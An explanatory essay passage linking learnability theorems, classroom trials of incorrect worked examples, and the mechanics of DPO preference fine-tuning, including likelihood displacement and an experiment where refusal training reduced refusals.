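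But Johnson also thinks the theorem has little to do with real children, who grow up in ordinary surroundings and only have to learn something close enough to the language they hear. Johnson compares it to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that doesn't matter in ordinary use of a calculator.

### Giving right answers and recognizing wrong ones

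Gold's learner has to identify the concept exactly. A language model has an easier task if it only has to produce new correct answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that correct examples are always enough for this easier task. Their algorithm works for any list of candidate languages, provided each language is infinite, and for examples in any order. From some point on, everything it produces is new and belongs to the true language.

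One of their examples shows why producing new strings from a language is easier than naming the language. Suppose the language contains either all strings or only those of even length, and every string so far has had even length. No fixed number of such examples can guarantee a correct guess about which language it is, because a string of odd length might come next. But a learner that keeps producing new strings of even length will be right in both cases.

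*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a learner that uses the first candidate on the list that fits can get stuck on one that is too large, since no correct example will contradict it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm, summarized in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), avoids this by picking out a chain of candidates that fit all the examples, each contained in the one before. The algorithm considers more of the list as examples arrive, and takes its next string from the smallest candidate in the chain so far. Eventually the true language joins the chain and stays there. Every later candidate in the chain is contained in the true language, so its strings are also valid.

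The price is variety. The algorithm may retreat to smaller and smaller parts of the language, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. A model of this kind could go on writing valid proofs forever while using only one technique. (Theorists have continued this line of work, for instance with learners that have limited memory in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026).)

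Recognizing errors is harder. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is possible for exactly those collections in which a learner can identify the true concept. They turn any successful detector into a learner of Gold's kind. The learner runs the detector on each candidate concept in turn, as if the candidate were a language model's output. If a candidate lacks some true statement, the correct examples will eventually rule it out. If it contains a false statement, the detector will eventually flag it. The first candidate to survive both tests is the true concept. A detector that worked for every collection would therefore contradict Gold's theorem.

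Labelled errors make detection possible, but the proof is much less impressive than the result sounds. The detector checks whether the model's outputs include any statement labelled false, and reports an error if they do. Every false statement eventually appears with its label, so the detector never has to judge a false statement it has not seen labelled.

Karbasi and colleagues present this as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. That is a stretch, because developers can label only a tiny fraction of possible errors, and the theorem does not show that a model can generalize from those to the rest. Karbasi and colleagues also leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong.

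## Incorrect worked examples in the classroom

The learners in these proofs drop a guess as soon as an example contradicts it, but schoolchildren often don't. Suppose a pupil believes that a decimal with more digits is always larger. The pupil will agree that 0.47 is larger than 0.3, and further examples like this one will never reveal the mistake. The fact that 0.3 is larger than 0.25 contradicts the belief, so in theory a teacher could correct it without showing a wrong answer. But the pupil may memorize that fact and keep the rule. Education researchers have therefore tested whether it helps to also show pupils the wrong answer and tell them that it is wrong.

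Incorrect worked examples are step-by-step solutions that contain an error, which students study, explain or correct. Many papers call them erroneous examples. The error is typically a common one, and the materials often attribute it to an invented student to avoid embarrassing a real one. Many teachers are reluctant to use these examples because they fear that students will remember the error and repeat it.

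The trials are mainly about efficiency. Most of the students could presumably have learned the material from correct examples with enough time, so the trials test whether they learn more, or remember it longer, when part of the lesson is spent on errors. The result depends heavily on the comparison group, which studies correct examples in some trials and solves problems alone in others. Only a comparison with correct examples shows what the error adds, because a student who repairs somebody else's solution also sees most of a solution, which may help whether or not it contains a mistake.

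Researchers report the results as effect sizes, written *d* or *g*, which give the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. With an effect size of 0.5, the average student in the higher-scoring group scores above about 69 percent of the other group.

### Errors compared with correct examples

In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, Durkin (2009) studied 74 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils who were learning to judge the size of decimals. One group compared correct examples with incorrect ones, while the other compared correct examples with each other. The first group was better at learning the correct procedures and remembering the key concepts. Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson published the trial as a journal article in 2012.

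The pupils' explanations during the lesson suggest a reason. Those who saw errors talked more often about correct concepts, such as how large a decimal is. It is hard to explain why 0.25 is not larger than 0.3 without mentioning what the digits are worth, whereas a pupil with two correct solutions can just describe the steps.

*The Impact of Erroneous Examples on Students’ Learning of Equation Solving* (Zhao and Acosta-Tello, 2016) describes a trial in Dalian, China, with 90 fourth-grade pupils who were new to equations. The trial excluded anyone who could already solve one on a pretest. The incorrect example contained the same bracket mistake as the near miss that ended in x = 14/3. It changed 3 + 2(x + 1) = 7 to 3 + 2x + 1 = 7, and a cross marked the wrong step. The pupils studied their materials for ten minutes, rested for five, and then tried to solve five similar equations for up to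 15 points in total. Each group had 15 pupils whom their teachers rated high in prior knowledge of mathematics and 15 rated low.

| What the group studied | Average score, high prior knowledge | Average score, low prior knowledge | Average score, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct example, and an incorrect one with the right step supplied | 12.6 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| A correct example, and an incorrect one with an explanation of the bracket rule | 11.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
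| Two correct examples, with an explanation of the bracket rule | 10.7 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Both groups that saw an error scored significantly higher than the group that saw only correct examples. The fairest comparison is between the two groups that read an explanation (8.0 against 6.8 points), because they differed mainly in whether their second example was right or wrong. But the cross also drew attention to the step with the bracket, and the correct examples had no such mark. Without a group that studied correct examples with that step highlighted, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the error itself. It also can't show whether the advantage lasted, because the test came minutes after the lesson.

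Both trials were small. *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (Durkin, 2012) describes a later, much larger trial designed to find out why errors help. Pupils might need to compare a wrong solution with a right one, or just seeing the misconception might be enough. Durkin randomly assigned 342 fourth- and fifth-graders to compare correct and incorrect examples, to study both kinds one after another, or to study only correct examples one after another. They worked with a partner in their mathematics class for about two hours and answered prompts that asked for explanations.

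Durkin found no overall difference between the groups in their grasp of concepts, their use of procedures or the number of misconception errors they made. If comparison was what mattered, the pupils who compared should have done best, and if meeting the misconception was enough, both groups that saw errors should have beaten the group that did not. With 342 pupils, the trial would probably have detected a moderate advantage, though it could have missed a small one.

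The one difference was among pupils who had made few misconception errors beforehand. Those who studied the examples one after another had better procedural knowledge than those who compared them. Durkin suggests that comparison may overwhelm some pupils, but the difference appeared in only one outcome, so it may be due to chance. A more discouraging result is that after two hours of lessons designed to correct misconceptions, about 36 percent of pupils were still highly confident when they made errors.

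Durkin's larger trial deserves more weight than the earlier one, which had less than a quarter as many pupils. Its results make it hard to argue that putting a near miss next to a correct example is enough to improve learning. They don't show that errors are useless, though, and Durkin proposed repeating the comparison with more guidance for the pupils.

### Errors compared with problem solving

The most encouraging results come from trials in which the comparison group solved problems. *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014) studied 208 middle-school pupils learning decimals on a computer. One group had to find, explain and correct a fictional student's errors, while the other solved equivalent problems and received feedback.

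Adams and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on a test straight after the lessons. A week later, the pupils who had corrected errors did much better (*d* = 0.62). They were also better at judging whether their own answers were right (*d* = 0.49). *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015) reports a repeat of the trial with 390 pupils. It again found no difference at first and an advantage a week later, but the advantage was about half as large (*d* = 0.33). In this version, the computer asked both groups to explain their solutions and told both whether their work was correct.

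If studying errors mainly slows forgetting, a test given minutes after the lesson, like the one in Dalian, could underestimate its value. McLaren and colleagues relate the delayed benefit to "desirable difficulties", tasks that are harder at the time but lead to longer-lasting learning. In both trials, however, pupils who solved problems liked their materials more than those who studied errors.

But neither trial compared errors with correct examples, and worked examples of any kind tend to help. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies and estimated an average benefit of *g* = 0.48, which is between the two delayed effects for errors. A pupil who finds and fixes an error ends up with a complete correct solution, so pupils who only read correct solutions might have remembered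 as much a week later. The trials support replacing some problem solving with correcting errors, but they can't show that the errors themselves caused the benefit.

Cascade theory does give errors a special role. According to *The influence of the order and congruency*, it describes learning as a series of impasses, in which a learner gets stuck, reflects and finds a way out. An incorrect example is more likely than a correct one to get a student stuck, and in this theory the student learns from the resulting reflection. One might then expect students who are more confused by an error to learn more from it.

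Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019), in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, tested a version of this prediction with the computer logs of an earlier decimals study. They trained software to recognize a mixture of confusion and frustration ("confrustion") from what pupils did at each step. Pupils who worked on errors showed more confrustion than those who didn't. But within both groups, pupils with more confrustion scored lower on the immediate and delayed tests, though the link was weaker among those who worked on errors. Richey and colleagues conclude that the pupils who worked on errors learned more despite confrustion, not because of it. The correlation can't quite establish this, since weaker pupils are likely to be more confused and to score lower anyway, but it doesn't support the idea that confusion is useful in itself.

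Older students have shown less benefit. In *Refuting Misconceptions*, Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020) had 75 undergraduates practise fraction arithmetic on a computer. For 39 of them, the program added incorrect examples containing typical mistakes, such as adding the top and bottom numbers separately to get 1/4 + 1/4 = 2/8. Both groups improved, and there was no significant difference between them. A trial of this size can reliably detect only a large effect, so the result is weak evidence against adding incorrect examples.

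### A trial with both comparisons

In a trial published in 2020, Christina Barbieri and Julie Booth compared incorrect examples with both correct examples and problem solving. Barbieri and Silla later went back to the students' worksheets to find out how the examples had worked (*Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, 2023). The 206 students, mostly eighth-graders, came from eleven algebra classes at a school in the American Midwest. They completed four assignments on quadratic equations over several weeks.

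One of the equations was x² + 8x − 48 = 0. To factor it, a student needs two numbers that multiply to −48 and add up to 8, which are 12 and −4. The incorrect example used 24 and −2. These multiply to −48 but add up to 22, so the example meets one condition and fails the other, like a near miss for the lamp with five switches.

Barbieri and Booth divided the students into four groups of about 50. One group studied the correct solution and explained why it used 12 and −4. A second studied the incorrect solution and explained why 24 and −2 would not work. A third saw the correct solution but was asked why the fictional student couldn't use 24 and −2 instead, so these students considered the error without seeing anyone make it. These three groups then solved a similar problem, while the control group solved two problems each time and studied no examples.

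All three groups with examples beat the control group on a test of algebraic concepts by about the same amount. On a test of solving equations, only the students with incorrect examples did significantly better than the control group, but they did not do significantly better than the students with correct examples. The results therefore don't show that the gain in equation solving was specific to incorrect examples, although Barbieri and Silla describe it that way. Two groups can perform almost equally even if one clearly beats the control group and the other narrowly fails to. Nearly a quarter of the final tests were missing, mostly for ordinary reasons such as absences, which makes small differences harder to detect.

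Barbieri and Silla listed 41 conceptual mistakes that the worksheets' examples targeted and counted how often students made them on the practice problems. All three groups with examples made fewer of these mistakes than the control group, which accounted for part of their advantage on the test of concepts. Correct examples reduced the mistakes as much as incorrect ones did, although Barbieri and Silla had expected incorrect examples to reduce them the most. Students who studied errors did not become more likely to make them, so the teachers' fear looks unfounded, at least in this study.

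In their explanations, students who saw errors wrote slightly more about the steps of the solution, and students who wrote more about steps did slightly better at solving equations. Both the difference in explanations and the indirect effect of seeing errors on scores, through the explanations, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051 and 0.054). Incorrect examples may therefore help students by directing their attention to the procedure, but the effect is small and the evidence is weak.

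This also differs from Durkin and Rittle-Johnson's account of their decimals trial, in which errors seemed to help because pupils talked more about concepts. In the algebra trial, explanations about concepts did not predict success with equations. Barbieri and Silla think the two teams may have sorted explanations differently, and that some explanations Durkin and Rittle-Johnson counted as conceptual would have been procedural under the algebra trial's scheme.

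### What the combined results show

Barbieri and colleagues combined the results of many trials in a meta-analysis, which makes small effects easier to detect. They found that studies with only correct examples had larger effects than studies with incorrect examples, whether shown alone or with correct ones. On its face, this is evidence against using near misses.

Most of this evidence is indirect. It comes from comparing different studies, which may also have differed in the students' age, the topic or the difficulty of the test, so a difference in results may not be due to the type of example. Barbieri and colleagues' analysis also leaves out some trials that compared correct and incorrect examples directly. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson's trial, for instance, is not among the studies marked as included in the reference list, probably because the analysis was about the benefit of having worked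 examples at all, and that trial had no group without them.

The finding also seems to depend on which studies are included. The same four researchers presented an earlier version of the analysis as a poster, *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022). They drew on 40 articles, only seven of which had studies with incorrect examples, and found that the type of example made no significant difference. Individual effects ranged from −1.80 to 4.66. With so much variation and so few studies of incorrect examples, adding or excluding a handful of studies could easily change the result.

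A later meta-analysis, *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025), looks specifically at errors. It combines 177 effects from 42 papers and reports an average benefit of *g* = 0.136, which is statistically significant but small. The average student who studied errors would do better than about 55 percent of the students who did not, compared with 50 percent if studying errors made no difference.

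Even this figure probably overstates what errors add to correct examples, because it combines trials whose control group studied correct examples with trials whose control group solved problems. If worked examples generally beat problem solving by nearly half a standard deviation, the problem-solving trials should have raised the average, and the advantage over correct examples may be close to zero.

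For ordinary students with ordinary materials, swapping some correct examples for incorrect ones makes little difference on average. But the average effect would also be near zero if incorrect examples helped some students and held others back, and several researchers have found signs of this.

### When an error helps

Researchers have discussed prior knowledge more than any other factor. According to Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues, a student given an incorrect example has to remember the correct steps, find the one that is wrong, explain what is wrong with it and replace it. A student who has not yet learned the correct steps can't do the rest.

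Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues summarize two trials that fit this account. In 2007 Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl had university students explain correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. Students who already knew a fair amount learned more when some of the solutions contained errors. Those who knew little learned from the errors only if the materials highlighted them. In 2014 Tim Heemsoth and Aiso Heinze reported on sixth-graders who learned to multiply and divide fractions over eleven lessons, with either correct or incorrect examples. The incorrect examples improved fraction skills only for pupils with high prior knowledge, while pupils with low prior knowledge did better with correct examples.

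Pupils in Heemsoth and Heinze's study who worked with incorrect examples did gain a better understanding of incorrect strategies. Researchers call this negative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what doesn't work. Weaker pupils could apparently get better at recognizing mistakes without getting better at fractions, so incorrect examples may look more useful on a test that asks students to spot errors than on one that asks them to solve problems. The theory of language generation describes the reverse case, in which a learner can give right answers without being able to recognize wrong ones.

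In other trials, weaker students also benefited from errors. In the decimals trials by Adams and by McLaren and their colleagues, pupils with low and high prior knowledge benefited about equally. Zhao and Acosta-Tello had predicted that only stronger pupils would benefit, and they say that their results support this, but their analysis shows a similar gain from errors for pupils with low and high prior knowledge. Those with high prior knowledge scored about eight points more than the others in every group.

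Barbieri and Booth even found, in a trial published in 2016, that errors especially helped students who knew little. The trial was small, and many students dropped out. What Works Clearinghouse's *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2026), a review by the US government's service for assessing education research, reports a sample of 81 eighth-graders and accepts the trial only "with reservations", although the students who remained in each group had been similar enough at the start.

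Part of the disagreement may come from how much help the materials gave. Große and Renkl's weaker students needed someone to point out the error, and the trials in which weaker students kept up generally provided this or similar help. The worksheets in Dalian marked the wrong step with a cross. The computer program in the decimals trials led pupils through finding and fixing the error and told them whether they had succeeded. If so, how much prior knowledge a student needs depends partly on the materials, because good ones can supply some of it.

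Marking where the error is can also show pupils which difference to think about, much as isolating a single difference did for Winston's program. One pupil in Dalian described noticing the cross, wondering why that step was wrong, going back to the correct example and realizing that the 2 had to multiply both terms in the bracket. Each incorrect example in that trial contained only one false step, so no second error could mislead pupils.

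It is less obvious what a student should learn about the error once it has been located. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples had smaller effects when they came with prompts asking students to explain them. In the 2025 meta-analysis, by contrast, incorrect examples helped more when students had to explain the error or were given an explanation of it than when there was no explanation.

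These findings can both be true. Students can follow a correct solution as it is, and a prompt to explain it may take time and effort away from learning the steps. A wrong solution helps them little until they know what is wrong with it. But most of the studies in the 2023 analysis used correct examples, so its result is only weak evidence about errors. The findings also don't establish whether students should produce the explanations or the materials should provide them, because the later meta-analysis groups the two together.

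Research on medical students suggests that harder tasks call for fuller explanations. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Robin Stark and colleagues, which used computer-based examples to teach diagnosis. Students with little prior knowledge benefited from correct and incorrect examples when the examples came with elaborate feedback. In the Dalian equation trial, however, pupils who saw only the corrected step did at least as well as those who read an explanation of the bracket rule. The error was simple, so the correction showed nearly everything that needed explaining. A wrong diagnosis may rest on a chain of plausible judgments, and the right diagnosis alone would not show a student which of them were wrong.

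It also seems natural to use errors that students actually make. Other errors would only teach them to avoid something they would never have done, so nearly all of these trials used common mistakes. *Learning from errors*, a paper on teaching medical statistics, defines an incorrect example as one that includes a common and well-documented misconception, prompts or hints, and the correct solution.

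The direct evidence for this condition is weaker than its popularity suggests. To test it, researchers would have to give some students errors they tend to make and others errors they don't. Durkin's larger trial came closest, because it measured how often pupils made misconception errors beforehand. Pupils who made them often should have gained the most from studying them, but they performed about the same whether or not their materials contained errors. Perhaps incorrect examples help only when a misconception is common enough to be worth correcting but weak enough to change in two hours of work with a partner.

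A 2025 review of 40 studies by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer also found that the benefits of errors depend on these circumstances. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for teachers from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, lists the prompts and feedback, the task's complexity and the student's prior knowledge as factors. It advises introducing error analysis gradually, as students gain expertise. This advice is sensible, but it means students should learn from correct examples first, and near misses are most useful for refining what they already partly know.

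## How preference fine-tuning turns a pair into an update

On the worksheets in Dalian, a cross marked the wrong step, but a preference pair shows only which answer is better. Any information about where the worse answer went wrong has to come from comparing the two, which DPO does by subtraction.

### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, defined a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. For a single pair it is

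loss = −log σ(β × margin), where margin = (C − C₀) − (R − R₀).

C is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the chosen answer to the prompt, and R is the same for the rejected answer. C₀ and R₀ are the corresponding values for the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference fine-tuning. The margin is therefore how much the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one since training began. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developers choose β, a positive constant that is often 0.1.

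The formula comes from an older method that uses a separate reward model and assumes that people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward). That method trains the language model to maximize reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the ideal solution, an answer's probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by e to the power (reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward. If a model is the ideal solution for some reward, the chosen answer's reward is β(C − C₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The rejected answer's reward includes the same constant, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other.

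Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that comparisons can never determine this constant. For the same reason, the loss does not change if C and R rise or fall together by the same amount.

To reduce the loss, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

β × σ(−β × margin) × (∇C − ∇R).

This is the negative gradient of the loss. ∇C lists, for every parameter, how fast C would change if that parameter increased, and ∇R does the same for R. The step therefore pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. Its size depends on σ(−β × margin), which starts at 1/2, shrinks towards 0 as the margin shifts in favour of the chosen answer, and grows towards 1 if it shifts in favour of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

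### Where the two answers diverge

A language model predicts text in tokens (words or parts of words), and each token's probability depends on everything before it. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For 3(x − 2) = 12, the correct solution is the chosen answer and the near miss is the rejected one. We treat every number and symbol as a token.

Both solutions begin with the same line, followed by "3x −". These tokens have the same context in both answers, so they contribute equally to C and R and to both gradients, and the subtraction cancels them. The first tokens that differ are the 6 in "3x − 6" and the 2 in "3x − 2". Their context is also the same, so training makes 6 more probable relative to 2 at the point where the incorrect solution expands the bracket wrongly.

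The next tokens, "= 12", are in both answers but follow a 6 in one and a 2 in the other. The model may give them slightly different probabilities, and their gradients differ too, so they don't cancel exactly. The chosen answer then has "3x = 18" and the rejected one has "3x = 14". The equation 3x = 14 follows correctly from 3x − 2 = 12, but DPO still pushes its probability down because it is in the rejected answer. The subtraction therefore shows where the answers start to differ, but it doesn't separate the mistake from the later steps that follow from it.

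The probability of the shared opening can still change as a side effect, since the model uses the same parameters for all its predictions. The shared tokens' terms cancel exactly only because DPO adds up log-probabilities. SimPO, a popular variant, averages them over each answer's length, so a shared token has a weight of 1/20 in a 20-token answer but 1/40 in a 40-token one, and its terms don't fully cancel.

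Winston's program turned a difference into a condition, such as "the posts must support the top". DPO instead makes small changes to many parameters, which make 6 somewhat more probable than 2 after this particular opening. Whether the model also gets better at expanding 5(x − 4) depends on how much its processing of the two problems overlaps, and the loss doesn't require any overlap. Because the changes are small, a wrong label does less harm, as many other pairs can outweigh it.

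### How the loss can improve while the chosen answer loses

Suppose β is 0.1, and the model starts with a log-probability of −2 for the chosen answer and −2.5 for the rejected one. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Before training | Both answers fall | Chosen answer rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen answer | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Log-probability of rejected answer | −2.5 | −6 | −4 |
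| Margin | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Probability of chosen answer | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.368 |
| Probability of rejected answer | 0.082 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Probability of all other answers | 0.783 | 0.948 | 0.614 |

In the middle column, the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 3.5, so the margin is 2.5. The loss improves to −log σ(0.25) = 0.576, even though the chosen answer is much less probable than before. The right-hand column has the same margin and the same loss, so the loss is no basis for preferring it to the middle column.

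During preference fine-tuning, the probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the training loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It can be harmless, for instance if the probability goes to rewordings of the same answer. The paper calls it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers.

Several teams had already seen such falls and blamed them on limited model capacity, interference between training examples, answers with many tokens, or the earlier SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

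| Model | Chosen and rejected token | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Mainly forms of "yes", but also "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "yeah", but also "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "maybe", "no" and "never", but also "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |

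A model treats "No", "no" and "No" after a space as different tokens, so one form of a word can lose probability while another gains it. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, as in the last row, the probability went to harmless variants of the chosen word, but when they had similar meanings, much of it could go to words that meant the opposite. Razin and colleagues found similar results with models that had skipped the SFT stage, so the effect doesn't require SFT.

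### Why similar pairs are most at risk

The model represents the text so far as a vector, a long list of numbers, and has another vector for each possible next token. It scores a token by multiplying the numbers in the same positions in the two vectors and adding the products, then turns the scores into probabilities. DPO moves the vector for the text in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

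An invented example with two numbers per vector shows what can go wrong. The first number measures how negative a word is and the second how emphatic it is, so "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, −1). Adding this difference to the text's vector lowers the score of "Never" by 1.24 and that of "No" by 0.2, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. If the rejected token had been "Yes", the difference would have been (2, 0), and adding it would have raised the score of "No" by 2.

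"No" and "Never" are both negative, and the subtraction removes most of what they have in common. The main remaining difference is that "No" is less emphatic, which is no reason to disagree with the statement. In the algebra example, the same subtraction helped because it removed the shared opening and left the mistake.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified model in which training can adjust the text's vector freely. The more closely the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens align, the stronger the downward push on the chosen one. For longer answers they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

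CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺.

At each position in an answer, the model computes a vector from the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. H⁺ is the sum of these vectors for the chosen answer, H⁻ is the sum for the rejected answer, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The first term is large when the two answers have similar vectors, in which case lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen one's. The second term measures how much raising the probability of each token in the chosen answer also raises the probability of the others. A high score therefore means a greater risk of displacement. A long rejected answer can also raise the score, so a second version uses averages instead of sums.

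The derivation describes only a single moment of training and simplifies some of the terms, so Razin and colleagues tested it. They scored every pair in two common preference datasets, picked groups of 512 pairs at five levels from lowest to highest score, and trained models on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts, the order was exactly as predicted. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group.

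Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so two answers that differ by a few characters are not necessarily the riskiest kind of pair. Arka Pal and colleagues had found displacement with small edit distances in controlled settings, but even the closest pairs in a general dataset may not be very close. Displacement is especially likely to do harm in mathematics, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong.

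### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

Razin and colleagues then looked for the problem in a realistic task. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two answers. If one refused and the other complied, the refusal became the chosen answer. If both refused or both complied, a separate reward model picked the better one.

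On the training prompts, DPO reduced Llama's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The rates also fell on held-out prompts. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain these drops.

For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Like "No" and "Never", both answers in these pairs are acceptable and they don't differ on whether to refuse, so the pairs are not near misses in Winston's sense. But the theory depends on how similar the model's vectors are, not on whether the rejected answer is wrong, so a pair with a real error can also be at risk. The theory also applies whether the answers came from the model or from a much stronger one.

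### Three remedies and their results

Developers can add an imitation term, the SFT loss on the chosen answer, which grows as that answer becomes less probable. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, instead adds a penalty only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its reference value. It subtracts the size of the fall, multiplied by a constant, from the margin. With a constant of 5, the middle column of the worked example would have a margin of −2.5 and a loss of 0.826, which is worse than before training. The right-hand column would keep its loss of 0.576.

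Developers can also remove pairs that are too similar. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The imitation term kept refusals from falling, but filtering led to more refusals. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back.

The filter tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, so part of its success may come from keeping pairs whose labels were actually about refusal. A dataset of more varied answers, written by many models and labelled by people, also avoided displacement without filtering. The experiment is strong evidence that training on nearly interchangeable answers can backfire, but weaker evidence that pairs of similar answers should be discarded when one contains a real error.

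A more recent comparison is less favourable to the two changes to the loss. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback. They also tested their own method, N-DPO, which penalizes changes in the combined probability of the two answers, averaged for length. Probability can then move from the rejected answer to the chosen one, but less of it moves to answers outside the pair. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to GPT-4's, after a correction for length.

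| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with imitation term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

DPO-Positive left the models no better than before, or worse, but it protected their general abilities. It raised average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests by about 1 point, while ordinary DPO lowered them by 1.6 to 3.3 points. DPO-Positive seems to have limited how much the models learned from the pairs as well as how much they lost.

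The imitation term did badly on two of the three models. One possible reason is that some of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback were worse than what Llama-3.1 could already write, so imitating them made the model worse. The choice of settings could also have contributed, and the comparison comes from a paper that introduced a competing method.

Im and colleagues also explain how ordinary DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen answers less probable. In Llama-3.1, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 in either direction. But the largest drop for any token in an answer was typically about 10, which divides that token's probability by roughly 22,000. One such token can lower the total log-probability of a long answer even if the model still predicts the rest well, so the total is a poor measure of how much the model has forgotten.

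Other researchers object that filtering throws information away. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and orders training by difficulty. Its method, MixDPO, did better than DPO-Positive and an added imitation term with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that a pair can contain useful information even if it is unsuitable for DPO's loss. If so, the problem lies partly in how DPO uses similar pairs. Closely matched answers have trained models well in some experiments.

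### What the loss fails to control

Both answers can lose a lot of probability even though DPO is supposed to keep a model close to its reference. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the penalty in the original derivation. For each answer, let t be its new probability divided by its old one. The penalty is the average of t × log t over all possible answers, weighted by their old probabilities. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the penalty is smallest when every t is 1 and the model has not changed.

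But Pipano and colleagues proved that the same DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the answers in the training data. For one answer by itself, t × log t is smallest when t is 1/e, or about 0.37. A model can therefore reduce this narrower penalty by cutting the probability of both answers and giving the rest to answers that never appear in the data. If some unseen answer has at least as high a reward, every ideal solution cuts both to 37 percent of their old probability or less. (The chosen answer in the worked example fell by exactly this factor.)

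The theorem shows that the loss allows displacement, but not that training will cause it. Pipano and colleagues replaced t × log t with a function that is smallest when t is 1. When tested on summarizing Reddit posts, the resulting method reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

Preference training can also change a model's internal state with little effect on the loss. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found that it adds nearly the same vector to that state at every position, in chosen and rejected answers alike. In the runs they measured, this shared shift lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 in both kinds of answer, but changed the margin between them by less than 3. Ranking losses depend on the margin, so they do little to limit the shift.

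A large enough shift in the wrong direction can make one token more probable than every other. Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank answers about driving by how serious their physical consequences would be. The model ranked the best answer first on 99.5 percent of new examples, but when it generated text, 96 percent of its samples degenerated, nearly all into repetitions of the meaningless string "textt". Of 17 base models, 14 collapsed in a similar way. Adding the learned shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not, which is good evidence that the shift was the cause.

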